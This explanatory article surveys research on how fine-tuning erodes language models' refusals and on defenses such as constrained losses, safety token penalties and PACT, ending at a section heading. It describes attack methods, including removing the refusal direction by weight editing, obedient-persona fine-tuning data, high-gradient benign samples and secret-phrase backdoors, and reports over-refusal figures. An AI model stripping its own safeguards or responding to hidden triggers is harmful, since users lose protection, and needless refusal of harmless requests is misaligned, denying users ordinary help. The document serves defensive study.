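# Safety adapters and safety-preserving fine-tuning: keeping a language model's refusals across tasks and base models

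## How refusal is trained into a model and how fine-tuning weakens it

Safety-preserving fine-tuning trains a language model for a new task while keeping its refusal of harmful requests. A safety adapter is a small set of added weights, stored apart from the weights for the task, that makes a model refuse such requests. Both respond to a problem that researchers measured in 2023. When a developer takes a chat model that refuses to help with fraud or weapons and trains it on ordinary material, such as customer questions or school mathematics, the model may refuse less often, even though the material contained nothing harmful.

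### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model begins as a *pretrained model*, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The result is an *aligned model*, usually released under a name ending in "Chat" or "Instruct".

The simplest way to train refusal is to collect harmful prompts, pair each with a suitable refusal, and adjust the model's weights to make that refusal more probable after the prompt. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on a family of chat models that later fine-tuning studies often start from, describes this step and two others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained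 to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Meta built a separate reward model for safety and gathered harder adversarial prompts for this stage. In context distillation, Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible before a prompt, kept the resulting safer response, and trained the model to give that response without the instruction.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does the comparison step without a reward model. It trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, gives a typical training order: supervised examples, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

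Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (*How I Aligned Your Model*, October 2026) measured how supervised and preference training change refusal. They trained several open models on a mixture of refusals, harmless answers and general instructions, then applied DPO to responses sampled from each model itself. They tracked the *attack success rate* (ASR), here the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, and *over-refusal*, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. For the instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B, ASR on a multilingual set of harmful prompts fell from 21.5% to 4.3% after the supervised stage and to 2.9% after DPO. Over-refusal on closely matched harmless prompts rose from 2.7% to 28.4% after the supervised stage, then fell to 19.8% after DPO. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 83.0% to 76.2%. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model did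 better, with ASR falling from 10.3% to 1.4% and over-refusal from 10.3% to 6.3%. Some of the measured over-refusal may be reasonable caution, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

Safety training is therefore itself a kind of fine-tuning, with side effects on other behaviour. Training for other behaviour has side effects on safety.

### Why developers fine-tune again, and what LoRA does

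Aligned models are general-purpose, but most products need something narrower. Qi, Zeng and colleagues noted in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that Meta's guide to Llama 2 recommends fine-tuning for custom products, and that OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo after early customers reported better results on common uses. Developers can instead write a long prompt full of instructions and examples, but this adds computation to every request and often works less reliably. The *base model* is the model of a given family and size that a developer builds on, such as Llama-2-7B. Training its aligned version further on a task produces a *fine-tuned model*.

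Each training example consists of a system prompt *s* (standing instructions from the developer), a user message *u* and a desired answer *a*. Starting from the aligned weights θ, training looks for a change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ).

Δθ is the *task update*. The sum runs only over the task's examples. If none of them pairs a harmful prompt with a refusal, training does not penalize a change that weakens refusal, as long as the change makes the task answers more probable.

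In full fine-tuning, Δθ has as many entries as the model has weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much smaller update, low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix W with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA leaves W frozen and computes with

W + BA,

where B has *d* rows and *r* columns, A has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is small. An input x goes through both parts, giving Wx + BAx, with the second term scaled by a constant α/r. A starts from random numbers and B from zeros. Their product is then zero, so at the start of training the model behaves exactly as it did before.

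For a d × k matrix, LoRA at rank r trains r(d + k) parameters instead of d × k, by the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). For one 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 trainable parameters instead of 16,777,216, or one in 128. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for a task from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes by adapting only some attention matrices at rank 4. At that size, a hundred task versions plus the shared base model need about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

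A developer can add BA into W before deployment, so the model runs no slower, and can later subtract it and add the product of a different pair of matrices. Safety adapters use the same arrangement. Refusal might be shipped as a detachable pair of thin matrices, just as a task can be, though whether safety separates so cleanly from the rest of a model is disputed.

Even when W is frozen, the added term can cancel or redirect its contribution, because every input passes through the sum of the two. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning with LoRA eroded refusal even though it trained only a small fraction of the parameters.

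### The first demonstration

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, the open Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and compared their answers to harmful requests before and after. They wrote 330 test prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 was the *safety judge*, the model that labels responses. It received the policy, the prompt, the response and a scoring guide, and scored the response from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

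They first trained for five passes (epochs) on 10, 50 or 100 pairs of deliberately harmful requests and answers. They also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to adopt an absolutely obedient persona. Lastly, they trained for one epoch on three popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers: Alpaca, Dolly, and LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs text with images. For Llama, they used the officially recommended settings in these runs.

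| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedient-persona examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not run | 0% → 18.8% |

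The starting values differ because the test kept each dataset's own system prompt. Safety training had used thousands or millions of examples, whereas training on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service and took five weight updates on Llama.

The harmless datasets did less damage, but they are more troubling for an honest developer, who has no reason to suspect the data. Higher learning rates (larger steps) and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, while more epochs did not reliably do so. In all the harmless cases shown, refusals weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories.

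As a remedy, Qi and colleagues also tried adding harmful prompts paired with refusals to the training data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca, 500 such examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. Both rates were still well above the model's 5.5% before fine-tuning.

### Some harmless samples do far more damage than others

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the samples in Alpaca and Dolly that contribute most to the loss of safety. They scored each sample by the size of its gradient, which reflects how strongly training on it would change the aligned model's weights. Samples with very high scores are outliers, unlike what the model would write itself. The first version of the score mostly selected answers a few tokens long, and a model trained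 on them answered harmful questions in a word or two. A corrected score also favoured longer answers, and training on the samples it selected led the model to give detailed harmful responses.

Guan and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured its harmfulness with the same 330 prompts and 1-to-5 scale. Its average score was 1.18 before fine-tuning. Training on 100 random samples barely changed the score, which was 1.13 with Alpaca and 1.21 with Dolly. Training on 100 selected samples raised it to 3.47 and 3.71, respectively, close to the 3.55 produced by openly harmful data. Samples chosen with the 7-billion-parameter Llama also weakened the safety of models from other families and of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, even when the researchers trained those two with LoRA. Toxicity filters flagged few of the samples because they contain nothing toxic.

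All the selected samples were already in the public datasets, but training on the complete datasets raised the score only to 1.38 and 1.61 because ordinary data diluted them. The high scores therefore better reflect what an attacker would get by deliberately picking out these samples than what a typical developer would get. Even so, when selected samples made up only 1% of a set of 2,000 Dolly samples, the score rose well above that of a random set.

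Fine-tuning affects the safety of newer models less consistently. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them after every epoch. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first and second epochs, then less common later. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, the smallest Llama was less safe on average, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen was safer. Researchers testing a method that appears to prevent a loss of safety therefore have to show that plain fine-tuning causes one on the same model and task.

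### Why harmless data weakens refusal

Qi and colleagues offered two explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier training when it trains on something new. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on data in which every request gets an answer makes the model more likely to answer. Guan and colleagues explained the effect of very short answers by *shallow alignment*, the idea that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, where an apology or an agreement begins. A dataset of very short answers concentrates nearly all of its training signal on those tokens. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite other researchers who attribute the loss to a general brittleness in what alignment training changes, or to a tendency of the original pretrained model to resist alignment.

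None of these experiments settles which explanation is right. The results fit better with forgetting that depends on how far the weights move than with forgetting that depends only on the amount of new training. A hundred selected samples did a lot of damage while a hundred random ones did none, and the selection favours samples with large gradients. Large learning rates also did more damage in the earlier study. Shallow alignment explains the short answers well, but less obviously the longer ones. The explanations could all be true, and each has led to its own safeguard.

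### The refusal direction and the safety vector

Many safeguards depend on finding refusal somewhere inside the model, and they look in two different places. One is the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave 13 open chat models 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the user's request and the start of the response, and for each layer and token position took the difference of the two means:

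r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts.

They kept the one difference that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts. This is the *refusal direction*, r. When they removed the component along r from the activations, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction causes refusal and isn't just correlated with it.

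Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification, however. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond a model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts. A safeguard that strengthens refusal by pushing activations along such a direction is therefore likely to increase over-refusal.

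Researchers also look for safety in the weights. A *safety vector* is the difference between the weights of a safer and a less safe version of one model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe a common choice, the weights of the aligned model minus those of the pretrained model. This difference also contains everything else that alignment training taught, such as following instructions. A safety vector is different from a refusal direction, which in Llama-2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers describing a state of the model during one computation. A full safety vector for that model has an entry for each of its about seven billion weights. A *safety subspace* is a small set of directions, in activations or in weights, that researchers take to carry safe behaviour.

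### What the measures count

ASR once referred only to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model past its refusals, but researchers now use the term for plain harmful requests too. They also define success differently. Arditi and colleagues computed one score by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and another by using Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, to label the content as safe or unsafe. A response without the stock phrases can still be harmless, for example if it is nonsense or explains the danger of what the user wants. A refusal judge and a harm judge may therefore classify the same response differently, and judges also make mistakes. The harmfulness score of 1 to 5 is an average rather than a rate, so a score of 2 does not correspond to a fixed share of successful prompts.

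A low ASR means little without the over-refusal rate, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Neuwinger and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an ASR of 0.5% or less on translated harmful prompts but also refused 32% to 45% of the matched harmless ones. Task performance is the third necessary figure, since a fine-tuning method could keep refusal intact by teaching the model nothing.

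### Who can apply a safeguard

Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals that the developer wants to keep. Developers who train the model themselves can mix in safety examples, constrain the training, correct the model afterwards or attach a safety adapter, and they can test the model before release. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can do the same for its customers. These safeguards only have to handle ordinary data, because nobody is trying to defeat them.

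**Harmful examples in the data** may come from careless collection, in which case the developer can still act, or from a customer who hopes to remove the refusals. In the second case, it is the fine-tuning service that can intervene, because it keeps the weights and runs the training. It can screen the data, but when Qi and colleagues tried three automatic filters on their 100 harmful requests, the best flagged only 17. GPT-4 as judge caught all 100 harmful pairs but none of the obedient-persona examples. The service can also add safety examples without asking the customer. In the same study, mixing 100 of them with the 100 harmful ones reduced the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 91.8% to 23.0%. Finally, the service can test the finished model, but the test can miss a backdoor. One model in the study gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of plain prompts and to 63.3% of the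 same prompts with a secret phrase attached.

No one can reliably stop a person who holds a model's weights from deliberately removing its refusals. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal by editing the weights directly. They needed harmful prompts to find the refusal direction, but no harmful answers and no further training. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama-2 7B reached 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it, and whoever runs the model decides whether to include that prompt. A detachable safety adapter is even easier to defeat, since that person can leave it off. Tamper-resistant training may make deliberate removal harder, but a safeguard's success against accidental erosion is not evidence that it resists deliberate removal.

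### Preserving, restoring and transferring refusal

Papers on safeguards make three kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

A procedure *preserves* refusal if the model still has it when fine-tuning ends. Zhang and colleagues state the aim as a constrained problem: minimise the task loss over the update Δ, subject to

‖f(x; W + Δ) − f(x; W)‖ ≤ ε for every harmful prompt x,

where f is the model's response and ε a small tolerance. The aligned model before fine-tuning is the standard of comparison. By that standard, mixing safety examples into Alpaca preserved refusal only in part. The formula also keeps whatever faults the aligned model had, and because it covers harmful prompts alone, it puts no limit on over-refusal.

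A repair *restores* refusal to a model that has lost some of it. The evidence has to cover the aligned, damaged and repaired models. It also has to include task accuracy for the damaged and repaired models, because undoing the whole task update would restore refusal but lose the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

A module *transfers* refusal if it works on a model it was not made for. That model might be the same base model fine-tuned on another task, or a different base model whose weights may have different dimensions. A test of transfer has to use a recipient model that played no part in making the module. The results should include how much further training the recipient needed, since a module retrained for each new model is closer to a repair than a transfer.

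## Holding the first words of a response in place during fine-tuning

If refusal depends mainly on how a response begins, a developer could preserve it by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the first few tokens, while letting the model learn the task from the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued for this approach in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and designed a training loss to implement it. Three of them had also worked on the 2023 study of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

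### Where safety training changes a response

On the 330 harmful prompts of that earlier study, now a benchmark called HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then began the pretrained Llama-2-7B's responses with a similar opening and let the model continue. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the prompts without an opening, 16.4% with "I cannot" and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the pretrained Gemma-7B, the longer opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, a refusal is rarely followed directly by the refused content, and both models had already learned that pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more probable.

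To find out whether it does, the researchers had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the aligned model and the pretrained model the prompt and all the preceding tokens, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ π_aligned(v) log [π_aligned(v) / π_pretrained(v)],

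where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. For both Llama and Gemma the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

The models' behaviour fits this measurement. Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses nearly all these prompts, but the attack success rate was 42.1% when the researchers wrote the first five tokens of the harmful answer into its response, and 57.0% with 40 tokens. They trace the weakness to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then refuse. RLHF scores only responses that the model itself produces, and those soon all begin with a refusal.

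Fine-tuning also damages safety at these first tokens. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were largest at the first tokens, and ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Harmless data also produced large gradients at the first tokens. An aligned model assigns high probability to starting a helpful answer with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a dataset of database queries start with the query. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large updates needed to remove the friendly opening also disturb the refusal opening. Their explanation is supported by the results on Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarise, where ASR reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

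### The constrained loss

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log π_new for each token of the training answer, where π_new is the probability that the model in training gives to that token. Qi and colleagues replace this with

−(2/β) log σ(β log(π_new / π_aligned)).

Here π_aligned is the probability that a frozen copy of the aligned model assigns to the same token, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets the strength of the constraint at that position.

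The gradient shows how the constraint works. Let u = log(π_new / π_aligned). The derivative of log σ(βu) with respect to u is βσ(−βu), so the derivative of the whole loss is −2σ(−βu). Since π_aligned is fixed, u changes with the weights exactly as log π_new does. The gradient is therefore

−2σ(−βu) ∇log π_new.

Ordinary fine-tuning has the gradient −∇log π_new. The new loss multiplies it by a weight

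w = 2σ(−β log(π_new / π_aligned)) = 2 / (1 + (π_new / π_aligned)^β).

At the start of training the two models are identical, so the ratio and w are both 1. Suppose training then raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, a ratio of 10. At β = 2 the weight is 2/(1 + 100), or about 0.02, and the token has almost no further effect on training. At β = 0.1 the weight is 2/(1 + 1.26), or about 0.89, and training continues almost as usual. If the probability had instead fallen from 0.10 to 0.01, the weight at β = 2 would be about 1.98, and training would push the probability back up almost twice as hard. The weight never reaches zero, so the constraint slows drift away from the aligned model but doesn't prevent it.

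Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. The later tokens contain most of the task and, by their measurements, contribute little to refusal. Trials on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same β at every position support this. With β = 2 throughout, ASR after training on harmful examples was 0.5%, but accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell to 2.1%, from 25.5% before any fine-tuning. With β = 0.1 throughout, ASR was 86.2%.

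The loss compares the two models only on the training prompts and answers. If the data are harmless, the loss includes no harmful prompts, so the method preserves refusals only if constraining the first words of answers to harmless prompts also keeps the model refusing harmful ones.

### Results on harmful and harmless data

The constraint does nothing at the very first update, when every weight is 1. Qi and colleagues therefore added a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. They also tested the loss and the warm-up separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose ASR before fine-tuning was between 0% and 1.7%:

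| Training data | Plain | Plain with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Obedient-persona examples | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor, prompts with secret phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
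| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

Qi and colleagues credit the constrained loss with most of the improvement. Their results support this for harmful data, where warm-up alone left ASR at 89.4% and adding the constraint lowered it to 4.6%. But on Samsum, a harmless dataset, warm-up alone cut ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the constraint lowered it by only another 0.6 points. An honest developer could therefore get nearly all of the benefit by starting with smaller steps, which fits the 2023 finding that high learning rates do more damage.

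The constraint had little effect on two of the harmless tasks. Scores for overlap with the reference answer fell from 51.7 to 50.1 on Samsum and from 99.1 to 98.5 on the database queries. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%, a loss of about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT had no such loss, and the constraint reduced its ASR after harmful training from 81.6% to 1.9%. But plain fine-tuning on the harmless tasks had raised Gemma's ASR only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%, so there was almost no damage to prevent in those runs.

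### Holding the words of a refusal

Safety token regularization, introduced by Bach and Tran (2026) in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, selects tokens by identity, whereas the loss above selects them by position. Bach and Tran chose three common words, "I", "cannot" and "can't", from the stock phrases aligned models use to refuse. In each experiment, they used the tokens that make up one or more of these words.

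The method constrains *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to each token before converting them to probabilities. At every position in the training text, it takes the difference between the frozen aligned model's logit for each chosen token and the logit in the model being trained. The total loss is

ordinary loss + λ × (1/T) Σ_t Σ_k (ℓ_aligned − ℓ_new)²,

where t runs over the T positions, k over the chosen tokens, and λ sets the strength. The chosen tokens need not occur in the training answer. In a dataset of recipes, the penalty still applies to the score that the model would give to "cannot" at each step.

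Fixing the logit of a refusal's first token does not fix its probability, so whether the refusal survives still depends on how training changes the logits of competing tokens. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, "I" with a logit of 5 and "Sure" with a logit of 2. "I" then has a probability of about 95%. If training raises the logit of "Sure" to 8, the probability of "I" falls to about 5%, but the penalty on "I" is still zero because its logit has not changed.

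The method worked well with LoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model. After one epoch on Alpaca with plain LoRA at rank 16, the Llama 2 model gave harmful responses to 23.7% of test prompts. Holding "I" in place reduced this to 2.9%, and holding "cannot" reduced it to 3.4%. At rank 32, the rates were 31.7% for plain LoRA, 0.0% with "I" and 0.6% with "cannot". The baselines included two LoRA variants (DoRA and PiSSA) and several safety methods. SaLoRA, which constrains the weight update, came closest, with 3.5% at rank 16 and 4.4% at rank 32. On Llama 3, SaLoRA did slightly better than holding "I", with rates of 2.9% and 1.4% against 3.1% and 1.5%.

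Bach and Tran also trained the models on 100 purely harmful examples. The Llama 2 model's harmful-response rate was 62.3% after plain LoRA and 0.0% when either "I" or "cannot" was held in place. The Llama 3 model's rate was 12.7% before training and 47.3% after plain LoRA. It was 13.5% with "I" held, 7.7% with "cannot" held and 4.0% with both held.

The third dataset, 15,000 commonsense questions, tests accuracy more than safety, because even plain LoRA left the attack success rate at 0.19%. At rank 16, average accuracy was similar with the penalty (67.8%) and without it (66.8%). At rank 64, plain LoRA became unstable and its accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 70.8% with the penalty, so the penalty seems to steady training in general.

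Another experiment supports that reading. When Bach and Tran held randomly chosen tokens in place while fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model also ended up safer than with plain LoRA. They say the reason is uncertain. Any penalty that keeps the new model's outputs close to the old one's may limit the drift, in which case the refusal words matter less than the method's name suggests.

Bach and Tran choose λ for each dataset, with larger values for risky data and 0.1 for the commonsense questions. A fine-tuning service would therefore have to judge how risky a dataset is before choosing λ. Training also takes about a third longer per step than with plain LoRA.

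### Selecting safety tokens by comparing two models

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present PACT, a method that selects the words by measurement instead of by hand. An aligned model first answers a set of harmful questions. At each position in those safe answers, PACT subtracts the pretrained model's probability for every token in the vocabulary from the aligned model's. It averages these differences over all positions and answers to give each token a score d(v), and the 50 highest-scoring tokens become the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also "or", "but" and a comma. Wang and colleagues repeat the selection for each model.

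As a check, adding 5 to the logits of the 50 safety tokens while Qwen2.5-7B responded to harmful prompts cut ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas boosting random tokens gave 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens entirely raised ASR only to 41.5%, which suggests that the model can refuse in other words. The boost multiplies the odds of each token by about 148 relative to the rest of the vocabulary, and the experiment included no harmless prompts to test whether the model had simply begun to refuse everything.

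During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty over the safety tokens at every position of the answer:

ordinary loss + λ × average over positions of Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p_new(v)].

The sum covers the 50 tokens, p_new is the new model's distribution restricted to them, and q is the aligned model's distribution multiplied by the scores d(v) and rescaled to sum to 1. In the main experiments λ is 3. Because only q includes the scores, the penalty is above zero even for the unchanged aligned model. q gives extra weight to the tokens most typical of refusal, which may explain why some PACT models had a lower ASR than the aligned model they came from.

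The aligned model is a poor guide when the training answer is harmful, because its probability of refusing drops after several tokens of that answer. PACT therefore computes a second set of logits from the aligned model with the user's prompt removed, and blends the two sets. The second set's share is σ(I_new − I_no-prompt), where I is the fraction of the 50 tokens needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. A larger I means less certainty about how to refuse. Since I lies between 0 and 1, the share can range only from about 0.27 to 0.73, and it decreases at later positions.

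Wang and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 on 5,000 examples, of which 500 were harmful. The tasks were GSM8K, sentiment classification (SST-2) and news-topic classification (AG News), and Llama Guard 3 was the safety judge. They also retested the constrained loss of Qi and colleagues. Each cell gives task accuracy, then ASR on the HarmBench prompts:

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Plain | Constrained loss | PACT |
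|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 56.6% / 7.0% | 81.7% / 94.5% | 56.0% / 80.0% | 80.9% / 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 87.2% / 7.0% | 95.9% / 95.0% | 92.3% / 45.5% | 92.8% / 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 83.2% / 7.0% | 89.9% / 95.0% | 89.3% / 45.5% | 89.1% / 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.4% / 9.5% | 75.6% / 87.0% | 77.6% / 78.5% | 75.8% / 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 42.8% / 16.0% | 46.4% / 77.0% | 43.7% / 34.5% | 44.2% / 4.0% |
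| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 73.5% / 0.0% | 75.7% / 86.0% | 78.6% / 42.5% | 79.8% / 14.5% |

Two methods that constrain weights, Safe LoRA and AsFT, gave inconsistent results. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Safe LoRA kept HarmBench ASR at 9.0% but lost a little accuracy, while ASR rose to 95.0% with AsFT. PACT was more consistent, though Qwen's ASR after fine-tuning on GSM8K was 29.5%, still four times its starting rate. PACT training also took 1.6 times as long as plain fine-tuning and used 1.8 times the memory.

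The constrained loss did far worse here than in the original experiments, which used different models, test prompts and a different judge. Training was also much shorter there. Qi and colleagues trained on 100 harmful examples for at most 50 updates, while this set-up takes 7,500. If the constraint only slows the drift, the longer training gives the model much more time to drift. The listed training settings also include no warm-up, which accounted for the difference between 29.1% and 4.6% in the original experiments.

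In an ablation on Qwen and AG News that added PACT's parts one at a time, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary gave a HarmBench ASR of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the ASR to 69.0%, then weighting those tokens by d(v) lowered it to 51.5%, and finally blending logits computed without the prompt into the reference lowered it to 10.5%. Selecting a few tokens, the idea in the paper's title, helped much less than improving the reference.

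PACT's results also provide little evidence about harmless fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues removed the harmful examples from the AG News data, plain fine-tuning raised Qwen's HarmBench ASR only from 7.0% to 8.0%. With PACT, the ASR was 6.0%, but accuracy was 2.3 points lower. Neither this paper nor Bach and Tran's reports an over-refusal rate, which is an important omission because both methods act directly on words such as "I" and "cannot".

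### When the harm starts later in the response

Holding the first five tokens close to the aligned model's cannot give a model protection that the aligned model lacked. Llama-2-7B-Chat failed the 40-token test more than half the time even before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues ran this test on the aligned model and a retrained version of it, but not on models fine-tuned with the constrained loss. That loss would probably not improve the result, because β = 0.1 leaves the later tokens nearly unconstrained.

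Qi and colleagues retrained the model on 256 harmful prompts and, half the time, placed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal it had to learn. They mixed in the model's own answers to harmless Alpaca instructions to keep its other behaviour stable. This retraining reduced ASR with 40 harmful tokens in place from 57.0% to 4.5%, and lowered a score for general helpfulness from 51.8% to 49.5%. In the published version of the paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the harmful opening, and the protection extended only a little beyond the lengths used in training. When the opening was never longer than five tokens in training, ASR with 40 tokens in place was still 41.8%.

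The model retrained for deeper refusal also stayed safer after fine-tuning on harmless data. After ordinary fine-tuning on Samsum, its attack success rate was 2.1%, against 23.4% for the original model, although fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised it to 55.2%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) confirms that the depth of refusal depends on how a model learns to refuse. Averaged over three models, a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

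An aligned model seems to contain the information it needs to refuse partway through a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a response and reads the model's activations there. The further a response has gone, the more clearly those activations separate harmful from harmless content. Aligned models evidently represent the harm internally without refusing, and a constraint on opening tokens does not use that information.

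Safety token regularization and PACT apply their penalties at every position, so they could also reduce harmful content later in a response. Wang and colleagues tested a related case on Llama-3.1-8B. They added manipulative harmful prompts to the AG News training data, each preceded by "I'm sorry, I can't help you." HarmBench ASR under PACT was 5.5%, compared with 1.5% without the added sentence and 95.0% for plain fine-tuning. PACT therefore remained effective with misleading refusals in its training data. However, the test prompts were ordinary and did not force the model to begin with a harmful answer.

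### When the task needs an unusual opening

Suppose that every answer in a dataset must begin with a word to which the aligned model gives a probability of 0.001, and the task requires 0.5, which is 500 times higher. At β = 0.5, the setting for the first token, the weight falls to about 0.09 by the time training reaches that probability, which leaves some room to learn a new format. At β = 2, the weight would fall to 0.000008, and the model would in effect never learn the opening. The second token is less of a problem than it looks, because its probability depends on the first. After "SELECT", for example, an aligned model already gives a high probability to a database query.

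This may be why Llama-2-7B-Chat learned the database task almost perfectly under the constraint, even though it had to drop its usual friendly preamble. The constraint hurt performance more on other tasks. In the retest by Wang and colleagues, Qwen gained nothing on GSM8K under the constrained loss, while plain fine-tuning added 25 points of accuracy. On SST-2, where a one-word label would fall entirely within the constrained positions, Qwen gained about five points with the constraint and nearly nine without it. But Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did better on GSM8K with the constraint than without it, so the constraint's effect depends on how much the aligned model's usual opening differs from the one in the data, and perhaps on the training settings.

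Penalties on refusal words avoid this conflict because they leave "SELECT" alone, but they create another for tasks whose proper answers also use refusal words. "I" and "can" are the two highest-scoring safety tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, and a customer-service model might need to start every reply with "I can help with that". Neither paper tests a dataset of this kind.

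## Keeping the task update away from safety-relevant activations: SaLoRA, GuardSpace and RefusalGuard

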